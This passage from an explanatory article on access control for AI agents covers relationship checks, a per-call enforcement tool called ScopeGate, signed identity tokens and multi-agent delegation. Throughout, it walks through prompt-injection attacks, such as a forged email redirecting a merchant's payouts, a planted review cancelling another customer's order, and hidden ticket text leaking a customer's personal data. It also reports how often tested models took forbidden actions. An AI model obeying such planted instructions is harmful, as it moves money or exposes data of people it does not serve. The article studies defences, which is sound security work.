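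A second experiment kept the request the same and changed only the records. Six models took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that the requester lacked permission. When Zhao and Lin removed the evidence of whether the requester had permission, the rate rose to 10.3% (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points). Some models evidently took the action when they couldn't establish that it was allowed.

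Four privacy tasks account for 61 of the 100 such actions, and the difference on the other tasks is small enough to be due to chance. In one task, the agent needed consent from each person whose data it would use. The records showed consent for four people and contained nothing about two others, but models went ahead in 10 of 36 runs. A relationship check on each person would block the action, because no tuple records consent from those two.

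The other three tasks depended on a running total, such as how many people's records the company had already sent abroad. In the worst of them, models acted without the necessary evidence in 26 of 36 runs. Tuples that connect people to objects don't keep such a total, so a relationship check alone wouldn't have caught these cases, and the company would need another rule in code.

Zhao and Lin say these percentages do not estimate risk in real companies. AI agents wrote the tasks, and the authors used some of the tested models to repair them. The automated scoring missed 12 of 170 harmful cases in a separate test, so the true rate of forbidden actions may be somewhat higher than the table shows.

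### A model in place of the policy engine

A company could let a second model review each proposed action and make the whole access decision. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, another system for writing access policies. The reviewing model saw the policy, the stored facts and the request, and had to decide whether to allow the request. The policy engines' own answers were the answer key, so an engine would score 100% by definition.

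| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests approved, of 767 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |

Qwen3.5-27B nearly matched the engines. Its one wrong approval let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the policy gives a document's owner no rights over the folder. The safeguard model, which OpenAI built to apply written policies, wrongly denied Diana access to an expense claim she had submitted. It failed to follow the policy's chain of roles, in which a submitter is also an editor and an editor is also a viewer.

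Adding another reviewer doesn't reliably help. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and the safeguard model to approve, this eliminated the one wrong approval but also 171 correct ones. Having Qwen3.5-27B review requests after the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B worked better, eliminating 260 wrong approvals and eight correct ones. Even so, Qwen3.5-27B alone made the same single wrong approval as that pair and approved 109 more permitted requests.

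A model's answers can also change from one run to the next. In a separate set of written scenarios, Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 80 forbidden requests three times, changing only the random seed. In the simplest format, it approved 3 requests in the first run, none in the second and 14 in the third. When they asked for a longer, structured answer, it failed to give a usable decision on at least 117 of 160 requests in every run. The surrounding code blocked those requests, so a count of blocked actions would have included these failures as if the model had correctly refused.

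This variation helps an attacker who keeps trying. If a reviewer wrongly approves a forbidden request 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one approval. The attacker can also reword the request after each refusal, or hide it in a file, as the testers did with the medical assistant. A relationship check gives every attempt the same answer unless somebody changes the tuples or the policy.

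Jing and colleagues measured whether models can apply a policy. They did not measure whether the models resist text written to fool them, so even the near-perfect result doesn't show that Qwen3.5-27B could safely replace the engine. The replacement would also use a large model to approximate a lookup that ordinary code already does exactly.

A model's judgement is more useful on requests that the check approves, such as the instruction in the kettle review to cancel Ana's own order. A model that can see Ana's original request has a reason to refuse, because she asked only for a summary of the reviews.

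## Payment agents and the check on each tool call

In the fake shop and the medical assistant, someone had to write the ownership check for each tool. Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that takes each tool call from the model and runs the matching function. In June 2026 the independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three common agent frameworks, which found that none had such a check switched on by default. He then built one, called ScopeGate, to fill this gap and tested it on payment agents.

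### Which tools, and which values

Mellafe Zuvic's argument depends on the distinction between two controls, capability gating and per-call authorization. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has. For example, a company might give its support agent a refund tool but no tool for changing prices. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may run, given the values in it and the person the agent is serving. For a refund, those values include the amount and the account that receives the money.

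Frameworks often also check a call against a schema, which sets the type of each value. This check can reject a refund whose amount is a word, but it can't reject the account number acct_ATTACKER_999, which has the same form as the merchant's own. If no other code examines the call, the model has in effect authorized the payment it proposed.

Surapani and colleagues place another control between these two to check whether the current step needs the tool. An agent summarising reviews does not need a refund tool for that step, even if it will need one for the next customer.

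In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote 33 harmful variants of tool calls and ran them through increasingly strict checks. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks on the values let 18 through, and more careful ones let six through. Permissions tied to the user's task let one through.

The drop from 18 to six came from closing loopholes in how the simple checks compared values. For instance, a check that an email address ends in "shop.com" also accepts an address at "fakeshop.com". Aljumaily and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the checks, so their counts don't predict what share of real attacks each check would stop.

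### What three frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code for LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for code that checks the values in a call before the tool runs, always returns the same result for the same call, and blocks the call if it can't reach a decision.

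LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gives, usually check the form of the values the model supplies, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that run when a call happens, but a callback's return value can't reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and runs it. If no tool has that name, LlamaIndex sends the model an error message and doesn't treat the failed lookup as a security event.

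The stakes are highest for the Stripe toolkit because its tools move money. It limits an agent to a list of permitted actions, and the agent's key can restrict the agent further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three. Their designs leave authorization to the developer, and an agent becomes a confused deputy only if the developer gives it tools that change things without adding a check. He did not attack any live service or examine how Stripe's servers handle a call.

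Stripe runs a server that lets agents use Stripe through a common standard. The server's documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, marks refunds and sending money as actions that need human confirmation. The user must approve the request on Stripe's website before the agent can complete it.

Agents can also connect using keys that Stripe tags as belonging to an agent. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, default rules require approval when an agent uses such a key to create a refund or payout, but the account holder can change or delete these rules. The audit therefore doesn't show that a misled agent could issue refunds through Stripe without anyone noticing.

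LangChain also offers a review step, which developers have to add themselves. LangChain's *human in the loop* explains how to specify which tools pause for human review and how to make the pause depend on the values in the call. For example, a developer could let payouts to known accounts run and pause all others. The example agent in Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* similarly pauses before every refund.

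These controls depend on the reviewer's attention. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who they assumed would miss one bad call in ten at first and more with repeated requests. When the reviewer was the only safeguard, a fully compromised model got a severe action approved in every episode.

### One change of payout account

Suppose a merchant's agent reads an email that appears to come from the finance department, saying that the merchant's bank details have changed and giving a new account. The model treats the email as genuine and calls update_payout_account with the value acct_ATTACKER_999. If the call runs, the merchant's future payouts go to the attacker.

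Mellafe Zuvic reproduced the last step of this attack with real LangChain code and a mock payment system. He wrote the model's output in advance so both versions of the test started from the same call. Under LangChain's default dispatch, the framework found and ran the tool, and the mock system recorded the attacker's account. He showed the same result for LlamaIndex.

In the second version, the call had to pass through ScopeGate, which is an enforcement point with five stages:

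1. **Scope.** The tool must appear in the operator's policy. The tool update_payout_account does, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization.** If the policy has a list of permitted values for an argument, the value in the call must be on it. The only permitted payout account is acct_MERCHANT_001, so ScopeGate denies the call here and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a fixed maximum.
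4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require a key that identifies the request, so that the payment system can recognise a repeat. Trusted code must supply the key. This limits the damage if an agent gets stuck in a loop and sends the same refund again.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every stage. An error inside ScopeGate also leads to a denial.

A bug in the money stage of an early prototype let through NaN ("not a number"), the value programming languages use for the result of an undefined calculation. The stage denied amounts greater than the maximum, but a test of whether NaN is greater than another number is always false. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be within the allowed range, and NaN fails that test.

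The authorization stage checks an argument only if someone has listed its permitted values. If the policy lists the permitted payout accounts but not the permitted refund destinations, the model can send a refund to any destination, as long as the amount is below the ceiling. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such policies, also acknowledges that a monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy.

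A fixed list also blocks legitimate changes. A merchant who has moved to another bank can't use the agent to switch accounts until the new account is on the list. The operator needs a separate way to add it, such as a form that the merchant fills in after logging in and proving control of the account.

### Why the policy can't come from the model

ScopeGate works in this example because the email could change the account in the call but not the account on the list. If the model could also write to the list, the attacker could use the same email to tell it to approve the new account and then pay it.

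Mellafe Zuvic therefore forbids any part of the policy to come from model output, even indirectly or long before the attack. If an operator asked a model to read last year's invoices and draft a list of approved accounts, one forged invoice could put the attacker's account on the list. Months later, ScopeGate would approve a payment to that account, even though its code was working correctly. He also requires the policy to stay unchanged for the whole conversation, so that an attacker can't alter it between the check and a later call.

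Other designs draw a similar boundary. In *Agenra*, the agent may propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a monitor takes the destination and tenant from the tool's registration, so a destination that the model writes can't affect the decision. *ToolFence* (2026) is less strict and lets a separate model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent reads any untrusted text.

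Signing a payment order doesn't solve the problem either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, which record what a payment is supposed to be. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that the signature protects the execution of a mandate but not the reasoning that produced it. If planted text has already misled the agent, the signature will protect the wrong payment.

Because ScopeGate keeps the policy away from the model, it also returns the same decision whether a bad call came from an email or from a model that somebody had tampered with during training. But it can't control what the model writes to the user, so it wouldn't stop an agent from revealing confidential data in its reply.

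### How well ScopeGate did in tests

Mellafe Zuvic tested whether ScopeGate could be fooled and whether it blocked normal work:

| Test | Relevant calls | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised unauthorized calls | 48 | 0 allowed |
| Attacker model that learned from denials | 29 | 0 allowed |
| Ordinary permitted calls | 10 | 0 denied |
| Payouts proposed by a misled Latam-GPT | 10 | 0 allowed |

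The disguised calls included account numbers with extra spaces, invisible characters or lookalike letters. The attacker in the second test was another language model, GLM-5.2, which had 40 attempts and saw the reason for each denial. Nine of its attempts were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate correctly allowed, leaving 29 valid attacks. Latam-GPT, a language model adapted for Latin America, proposed the unauthorized payout in all ten trials.

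The zeros in the attack tests are not very surprising, because a disguised account number is a different string from the one on the list and an exact comparison rejects it. An attacker would need a programming error like the one with NaN, so the tests are best understood as a search for such errors. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the software and the 48 disguised calls, so he may have missed the same cases in both. He also ran ScopeGate inside the application, and the tests covered only its decisions, not whether a call in a real company could reach the payment system by another route.

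Ten permitted calls are too few to show that ScopeGate rarely denies a company's normal calls. Even if they were a random sample of those calls, seeing no denials would be consistent with a true denial rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

He also reports a separate test of how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call when planted text presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it at a mean rate of 0.603, against 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never attempted it, to GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time.

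The wording of the planted text greatly affected how often models attempted the action. Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7% of trials when the text was crude and in 45.9% when it fitted the task. But Latam-GPT's rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4% with the same change, so a more plausible attack doesn't always work better.

These rates count attempts, not breaches, because the test software blocked the real actions. He gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. He also assumes that companies use the cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer payments, but has no data on which models they use. If he is right, companies that chose a model for its price are the most likely to need a check like ScopeGate.

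### A larger test with human attackers

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a similar check on far more attacks. His company, APort Technologies, ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes for people who could talk a payment agent in a simulated bank into breaking its rules. He then replayed the 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without a check on each payment. The check follows the rules in his earlier paper, *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which also requires a fixed decision, and a denial if the policy is unavailable.

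Here the attacker was the requester and spoke to the agent directly. In the three contest levels that permitted only certain recipients, models without the check paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs. The check still allowed payments to permitted recipients, which went through in 25,370 runs.

Uchibeke counted a payment as a failure if the recipient was not on the list, and the check denies those payments. The zero failures with the check therefore show that the software applied its rule consistently, which is a useful but narrow result. The models also did well without the check, with a failure rate of about 0.2%, and five of the 14 had no failures.

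Of the 140 failures, 112 came from attackers pasting in a fake tool result to make it look as if the bank had already verified the recipient. This worked on seven models. It had no effect on the check, which compares the recipient with the list and does not use the conversation as input.

All 25,370 payments that went through also came from attack conversations. Uchibeke did not judge whether the payments were legitimate, and he ran no ordinary customer requests for comparison.

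### One agent for many merchants

ScopeGate isn't relationship-based access control, because its policy contains lists of permitted values and doesn't record how the values relate to each other. With one merchant this hardly matters. Everybody knows whose account acct_MERCHANT_001 is, and the list could be replaced by a single tuple:

```
account:MERCHANT_001   verified_payout   merchant:001
```

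The difference appears when one agent serves many merchants. A hypothetical platform has 1,000 merchants, each with one payout account. If the operator puts all 1,000 accounts on one list, every account is allowed in every merchant's session, including a florist's account in a bakery's session.

The florist is dishonest and sends the bakery an email with hidden instructions. When the bakery's owner asks the agent to go through her messages, the model proposes to change the bakery's payout account to the florist's. The florist's account is on the list, so ScopeGate would allow the call. An attacker without an account on the list could get one by signing up as a merchant.

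Adding the merchant's name to the call, with its own list of permitted values, wouldn't help, because ScopeGate checks each value separately. It would accept the bakery's name with the florist's account, since both are on their lists. With 1,000 merchants and 1,000 accounts, the lists permit 1,000,000 combinations, of which only 1,000 are correct.

A relationship check tests the combination. For a requester *r*, a merchant *m* and a bank account *b*, a change of payout account needs two conditions:

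Check(*r*, payout_manager, *m*) and Check(*b*, verified_payout, *m*)

The requester must have the right to manage that merchant's payouts, and the platform must have verified the account for that merchant. The agent would also need permission to act for this requester, as in the shop's delegate condition.

Suppose that the bakery and the florist each add a second verified account for savings. These calls could all occur while the agent is serving the bakery's owner:

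| Proposed change | One list for all merchants | Relationship check |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's payouts to an unknown account | Denied | Denied |
| Bakery's payouts to the florist's account | Allowed | Denied |
| Florist's payouts to the florist's savings account | Allowed | Denied |
| Bakery's payouts to the bakery's savings account, because of planted text | Allowed | Allowed |

The relationship check denies the third call because the bakery's owner has no right to manage the florist's payouts, even though the account does belong to the florist. Neither method stops the last call, which is a same-account harm. The money stays with the bakery, but the owner may be unable to pay her suppliers.

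With ScopeGate, an operator could get the same protection by writing a separate policy for each merchant and loading the right one at the start of each session. The platform would then have 1,000 short lists, which together record the same relation as the tuples. Tuples are more convenient when rights overlap, for example when an accountant manages payouts for 40 merchants because her firm has a contract with each of them.

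With either method, trusted code has to identify whom the agent is serving. ScopeGate's published algorithm takes only the idempotency key from its trusted context, so other code would have to choose the merchant's policy before ScopeGate runs.

Stripe lets platforms keep this choice away from the model. A platform can give its agent one key with permissions for many merchants' accounts, and the Stripe-Account header sent with the call selects the merchant. In Stripe's example, the developer sets this header in the connection settings, outside the arguments that the model fills in. A platform with one agent for all its merchants must still set the header correctly for every session. If the bakery's header were still in place when the agent began serving the florist, the florist's requests would act on the bakery's account.

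## Carrying the requester's identity to the check on shared servers

A platform that uses one agent for many merchants has to select the right merchant on every call. Relationship checks similarly depend on receiving the right identity, because they can't verify that the subject is the person the agent is serving. On a shared server, other code has to supply that identity.

### One call with a false identifier

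In the invented shop, Ana logs in and asks the support agent to summarise some reviews. A planted review tells the model to cancel order 52, which is Ben's, and to give Ben as the customer. The cancellation tool takes both values as arguments, so the model proposes this call:

```
cancel_order(order="52", customer="ben")
```

If the enforcement point uses the customer argument as its subject, it checks whether Ben may cancel order 52, and he may. If Ben has also made the support agent his delegate, both conditions hold, and the shop cancels his order during Ana's session. The tuples are correct and the check has no bug, but the blast radius grows from Ana's four orders to the orders of every customer who has used the agent, as long as the model can match each order to its owner.

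To fix this, the developer removes the customer argument from the tool. Ordinary code reads Ana's identity from her login session, and the model supplies only the order number. The check now tests whether Ana may cancel order 52 and rejects the request. Account recovery has no login session, so it needs some other proof of identity first.

The server must also keep each person's session separate. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a flaw called caller identity confusion in servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Stripe's agent server uses. Such a server stores the result of an authorization and reuses it for later calls, regardless of who makes them. If Ben authorized the server first, Ana's call could run with his rights, even though nobody supplied a false name. The paper presents a tool that traces each path from a tool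 call to a sensitive resource and flags those where the authorization is not tied to the caller.

### Signed tokens and token exchange

A separate service often holds the orders, and it has to determine from each incoming call which user the agent is serving. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS platform for running agents, gives an agent two ways to get a token for acting on a user's behalf. The agent's code can call *get_workload_access_token_for_user_id* with the user's ID as plain text, or *get_workload_access_token_for_jwt* with a token from the identity provider, the system that logged the user in.

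AgentCore also accepts a user ID as plain text in a request header, which is easier to falsify. AWS warns that the platform does not verify this ID against a logged-in identity. AWS advises developers to derive the ID from the authenticated user and to restrict which programs may send it. Otherwise, a logged-in user could impersonate someone else by entering a different ID.

A signed token contains the user's identity, an expiry time, and a cryptographic signature from the identity provider. Any change to the signed contents invalidates the signature. Injected text can make the model write "ben", but the model can't produce a token for Ben that the order service would accept. The agent could still misuse Ben's genuine token if it had one, so each session should have access only to its own user's token.

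The order service may need a different token from the one Ana received at login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to exchange one for the other. It extends OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. The exchange request must include a subject token, which identifies Ana, and may include an actor token, which identifies the agent.

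The new token can follow one of two models. Under impersonation it identifies only Ana, and the order service treats the agent as if it were her. Under delegation it identifies Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor, for example in this form:

```
{
  "sub": "customer:ana",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:support" }
}
```

The delegation token identifies both Ana and the agent making the request, and the shop's rule needs both. If the token identified only Ana, the service couldn't check which agent was making the request, and the shop's advertising agent could cancel her orders too.

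Support for the second form is uneven. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards include the actor field but no consistent way to use it across common token types. Naming both parties would also help investigators. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

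If the planted review makes the model name Ben, the result depends on where the order service gets its subject:

| Source of the requester's identity | Subject of the check | Order 52 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's customer argument | Ben | Cancelled |
| A user ID that agent code copies from the model's argument | Ben | Cancelled |
| A user ID that agent code copies from the login session | Ana | Refused |
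| Ana's signed token | Ana | Refused |
| An exchanged token for Ana and the support agent | Ana, with the agent as actor | Refused |

An ID copied from the login session is enough to stop a misled model. A signed token also protects against faulty or compromised agent code, which could send Ben's ID but couldn't forge his token.

### AWS's design for an agent shared by two departments

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in August 2026, applies these methods to an agent shared by a company's Sales and Finance staff. Sales staff may see contracts, and Finance staff may see invoices. When an employee logs in, the identity provider adds their department to the signed tokens. AgentCore verifies the signature, issuer, expiry and department before any agent code runs. The agent then uses three data sources, each protected differently.

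Customer records are stored in DynamoDB, an AWS database, and the agent's own role has no access to them. For each request, the agent sends the employee's signed token to an AWS token service and receives credentials that last 15 minutes and are tagged with the employee's department. The database's access policy limits these credentials to reading that department's section of the table. If planted text causes the model to request Finance records while serving someone in Sales, AWS denies the request because the credentials are tagged "Sales".

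The policy allows only two read operations, so a misled agent can't use these credentials to change a record. If the company added write operations under the same condition, the agent could change anything in the Sales section, because everyone in Sales has the same tag. A relationship check could limit the agent to the customers assigned to the employee it is serving.

The agent also reads sales data from Salesforce, an outside service, for which AWS uses token exchange. AgentCore verifies the employee and the agent, then exchanges the employee's identity for a Salesforce token. Salesforce finds the matching user and returns only the records its own sharing rules let that user see, so the agent's query needs no department filter.

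In this configuration, AWS sets the actor token to "None". Salesforce may recognise the registered application that requested the token, but the exchange doesn't identify the agent as a separate actor. AgentCore therefore has to check whether this agent may act for the employee.

Internal documents have the weakest protection. Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, a document search service, stores them with department labels. The agent's code filters every search by the department in the employee's token, so the model doesn't choose the department. But AWS's access policies can't inspect the filter, so AWS warns that this is "application-layer enforcement". A bug that dropped the filter could expose both departments' documents. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department, with its own access policy.

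AWS explains how to build this system but reports no tests of it.

### Cross-tenant leaks with and without a gate

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how well a filter protects documents when several tenants share a search system. They work at Red Hat and built their design into OGX, an open-source server for AI applications formerly called Llama Stack.

Search engines rank documents by relevance, and the most relevant document may belong to another tenant. Arceo and Narsing consider three ways this could cause harm on a shared server: a tenant writes queries to obtain someone else's data, a compromised client program skips the checks, or a faulty tool leaks data between tenants. They require the system to return document *d* for query *q* and user *u* only if:

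relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy.

OGX labels each document with its tenant when someone adds it. Before a search, it checks whether the user is allowed to use that collection, and afterwards it removes any passages the user isn't allowed to see. By default, a user has access to a resource if they own it or if attributes such as their team or project match. Both steps happen before the text reaches the model, which Arceo and Narsing assume could reveal anything it receives.

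The experiment used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. It compared four versions of the design, with and without the gate and with the cycle of model and tool calls on either the client or the server. Each version was tested with 300 searches for another tenant's documents and 90 prompt injections.

Without the gate, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage. Of the 90 injections, 72 leaked data when the cycle ran on the client and 56 when it ran on the server. With the gate, nothing leaked in any version. The injections leaked less often than the plain searches, and Arceo and Narsing attribute the injections' leaks to normal relevance ranking. An attacker could get another tenant's data without tricking the model, by asking for something that tenant's documents covered.

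The client version with the gate was safe only because the client used the gate. A compromised client could send its searches to an interface without one. Running the cycle on the server prevents this but added about three seconds to each request.

The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took about 14 of these, finding the tenant's document store took about 5, and applying the policy took less than one. The model's replies took three to seven seconds, so users would hardly notice the delay.

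Filtering after a search can also hide documents from people who are entitled to them. Some databases can't filter by tenant during a search, so OGX has to discard other tenants' passages afterwards. By then, those passages may have crowded the user's own out of the results. In a test of this method, the search found 100% of the relevant passages in a collection of 100 passages, but 0.2% in a collection of 50,000. Databases that filter during the search avoid the problem.

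The testers deliberately searched for other tenants' documents, so the leakage rate without the gate doesn't estimate leakage in normal use. The rate of zero with the gate follows from the design, as long as each login token leads to the right tenant and each document has the right label. The test used a mock login system that supplied the correct tenant, so it doesn't show how often a real system would misidentify the requester.

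### Relationship checks and writes

The OGX server could run a relationship check, Check(*u*, viewer, *d*), at the point where it evaluates the attribute policy *P*(*u*, *d*). The result also does not depend on the wording of the prompt. If every member of a tenant may read all of its documents, the two methods give the same answers. The measured delay may not apply to relationship checks, because a relationship engine sometimes has to follow several links between a user and a document, which could take longer than comparing attributes.

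The study provides less evidence about writes, because no agent in it tried to change anything. OGX can discard forbidden passages after a search, but a cancellation has to pass the check before it runs. This check is needed even when searches are filtered, because the model can propose cancelling order 52 without having retrieved it. It may find the number in a planted review or guess it.

*OGX* (2026), a later description of the server, states that its access control also covers tool calls and stored conversations. For validation, it cites the study by Arceo and Narsing, which measured only retrieval.

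### In the agent, at a gateway or in the service

Surapani and colleagues use one example to compare where the enforcement point could go. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary information to an outside address.

A guard beside the model can inspect the proposed email and block it, but it can't trace the request to the invitation unless other code tracks the source. A second agent that calls the email tool directly will bypass the guard. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without information about the task, it must either block all outside email or let this one through. A check inside the email service also covers calls that bypass the agent's guard, but it often lacks the user's identity. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several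 layers.

A relationship check wouldn't stop this email in any of these places if the user may read their own salary and send outside email. But the check is easier to place than a rule about the task, because it needs only the requester, the agent and the object. It can run inside the service without access to the conversation, as long as the call identifies both the requester and the agent.

| Place for the relationship check | Source of the requester's identity | How a call could avoid the check |
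|---|---|---|
| In the agent | Login session | By reaching the tool without going through the agent |
| Gateway | User token sent with the call | By going directly to the service |
| Downstream service | User token sent with the call | Through an unchecked operation in the service, or direct access to its database |

The service is usually the best place to check access, with rules about the task closer to the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel let callers reach tools without a model turn, which is another reason to put the check at the tool.

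Some services can't use a user token. Surapani and colleagues report that calls in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a different AWS product from AgentCore, carry the identity of the agent's service role but not that of the person the agent is working for. In such cases, a company can run the relationship check at a gateway that still has the user's token, and configure the service to reject calls from anywhere else.

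## A refund request passed between two agents

When one agent hands part of a job to another, it must pass along the requester's identity, and the results should go only to someone with a right to see them. *How ReBAC can Limit the Blast Radius of Agent Composition Flaws*, an April 2026 post on a security blog, uses a refund request to show how relationship checks can control who sees the results. The policy in its example prevents a leak of personal data but still allows a refund requested by a stranger.

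### How the details leak

The company in the demonstration has two agents. The support agent handles tickets and replies to customers. The ops agent, which has more privileges, can query the customer database. It writes its findings to a results store that the support agent can also read.

A stranger submits a ticket asking for a $2,400 refund on account CUST-001, which belongs to a customer called Alice. The ticket also contains a hidden instruction to include the account holder's full details in the reply "for verification". Without a check, the following happens:

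1. The support agent looks up the refund policy. Refunds over $1,000 require a review of the customer's financial records, which it can't access.
2. It delegates the review to the ops agent.
3. The ops agent retrieves Alice's record, including her social security number, address, balance and credit score.
4. It writes a note that contains her details and recommends approving the refund.
5. The support agent reads the note.
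6. It follows the hidden instruction and sends the stranger Alice's name, email address, phone number, home address and account balance.

A smaller leak could happen without the injection. The support agent might mention Alice's email address to confirm where the refund is going, and the reply would still go to the stranger.

### The tuples and the path search

The demonstration's policy consists of these tuples:

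```
agent:support   assignee       task:TASK-001
agent:ops       assignee       task:TASK-002
task:TASK-001   delegated_to   task:TASK-002
task:TASK-001   reader         results_store:TASK-001
task:TASK-002   reader         customer_db
task:TASK-002   writer         results_store:TASK-002
```

The first four steps pass their checks. At step 5, the support agent tries to read the ops agent's note, and the engine evaluates:

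Check(task:TASK-001, reader, results_store:TASK-002)

The engine looks for a path that would let TASK-001 read the note. TASK-001's reader tuple covers only its own results. Its delegation tuple leads to TASK-002, which can read the customer database and write to the results store that holds the note. Neither of TASK-002's tuples grants read access to the note, because the first covers only the database and the second only allows writing. The engine finds no other path and denies the read. The support agent then has no details to include, so it sends a generic reply even if the model still tries to follow the hidden instruction.

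This demonstration is limited evidence. The author scripted the agents' decisions, so it can't show how often a real model would follow the instruction or put personal details in the note. The engine is about 90 lines of Python and handles one scenario. The denial follows directly from the tuples the author chose to write. Choosing tuples for a real company would be much harder, and the author calls working out the relationships and boundaries the hardest part of adopting this kind of access control.

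### Why the subject is a task

The check here is on what a task can do, rather than on what Ana can do, as in the invented shop. If the ops agent itself held the reader relation, it would have the same access on every ticket it worked on, and there may be thousands. A task covers one piece of work, so the same agent can have different rights on different tickets. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* recommends a similar design, in which a task starts with no permissions and the application deletes the task's tuples when the work is done.

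The delegation tuple records where the work came from. If it also let the first task read the second task's output, the support agent could get around its own limits by asking the ops agent to fetch data for it. OpenFGA's guide also allows a sub-agent to share the original task. In the refund case, both agents would then share a task with access to the customer database, which would remove the boundary between them.

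A role check would have allowed the read, because the support role is allowed to use the tool that reads results. The company could have prevented this leak with roles by keeping the ops agent's notes in a store that the support role can't open. Task relations are more useful when the support agent needs some of the ops agent's results but not others.

The path search starts from a task and doesn't use the assignee tuples, so code outside the model has to establish which task the calling agent is working on. OpenFGA describes a rule that also requires a link between the task and the calling agent.

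If the code can't establish the task, it should refuse the call. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports a similar failure on a production platform, with no attacker involved. When a gateway failed to tie a user's session to a workspace, it fell back to the user's global access, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace. The engineers changed the gateway to reject the request instead.

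A test on a commercial product suggests that a task can sometimes be a better subject for an access check than the requester. In ServiceNow's Now Assist, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. This user submitted a ticket containing instructions to copy a restricted ticket's text into the new one. When an administrator had an agent process the new ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one. The restricted text ended up where the low-privileged user could read it, even though ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on.

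ServiceNow told Costello that the product was behaving as intended, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes him attributing the result to default settings. The agents ran with the administrator's rights, and a check of those rights would have approved every step because an administrator may read and change both tickets. A check of the task's rights could have blocked access to the restricted ticket if the task had a reader relation only to the new one. Costello didn't test such a check. He recommends human supervision of powerful tools and separate teams of agents, and AppOmni sells software that monitors agents.

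### The refund still goes through

The demonstration protects Alice's details but not her account. According to the post, "The refund still gets processed", because the ops agent's findings remain available to agents with the right access. A stranger asked for this refund, and no tuple connects the ticket's sender to Alice's account. The harm depends on where the money goes, which the post doesn't specify. The stranger gets $2,400 if the ticket can specify the destination, but if the money goes to Alice's card, the company has refunded a purchase she may have wanted to keep.

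The ops agent's database query has the same problem. TASK-002 can read the whole database, so the account number in the ticket determines whose record the agent opens. Restricting the task to CUST-001 would limit the damage to one record, but the stranger would still have chosen that record.

OpenFGA's guide advises applications that add tasks to an existing model to run two checks, one on the user's access and one on the task's. The demonstration has only the second. To add the first, the company needs to record who sent the ticket and who owns the account:

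```
customer:stranger   requester   task:TASK-001
customer:stranger   requester   task:TASK-002
customer:alice      owner       account:CUST-001
```

Trusted code writes the second tuple when the support agent delegates, so the ops agent works for the same requester. For a requester *r*, a task *t* and an account *a*, reading the account's record or refunding a purchase then requires:

Check(*r*, requester, *t*) and Check(*r*, owner, *a*)

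The task still needs its own permission for the call. When the stranger's request runs again, the ops agent tries to open Alice's record at step 3. The stranger is the requester but not the owner, so the enforcement point refuses. The ops agent then has nothing to write in a note, and the refund fails the same check.

| Step | Stranger's ticket, original policy | Stranger's ticket, ownership check added | Alice's own ticket, ownership check added |
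|---|---|---|---|
| Ops agent reads Alice's record | Runs | Refused | Runs |
| Support agent reads the note | Refused | No note to read | Refused |
| Refund | Processed | Refused | Processed |

The check has to cover the refund as well as the query. The author gives neither agent a refund tool, so another part of the system must issue the payment, and that part might act on a request that never went through the ops agent.

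The new check also depends on knowing who sent the ticket. If the stranger sent it by email, the company has only the sender's address, which is easy to forge. The company could hold the refund until the sender logs in to the account.

### When honest work needs the result

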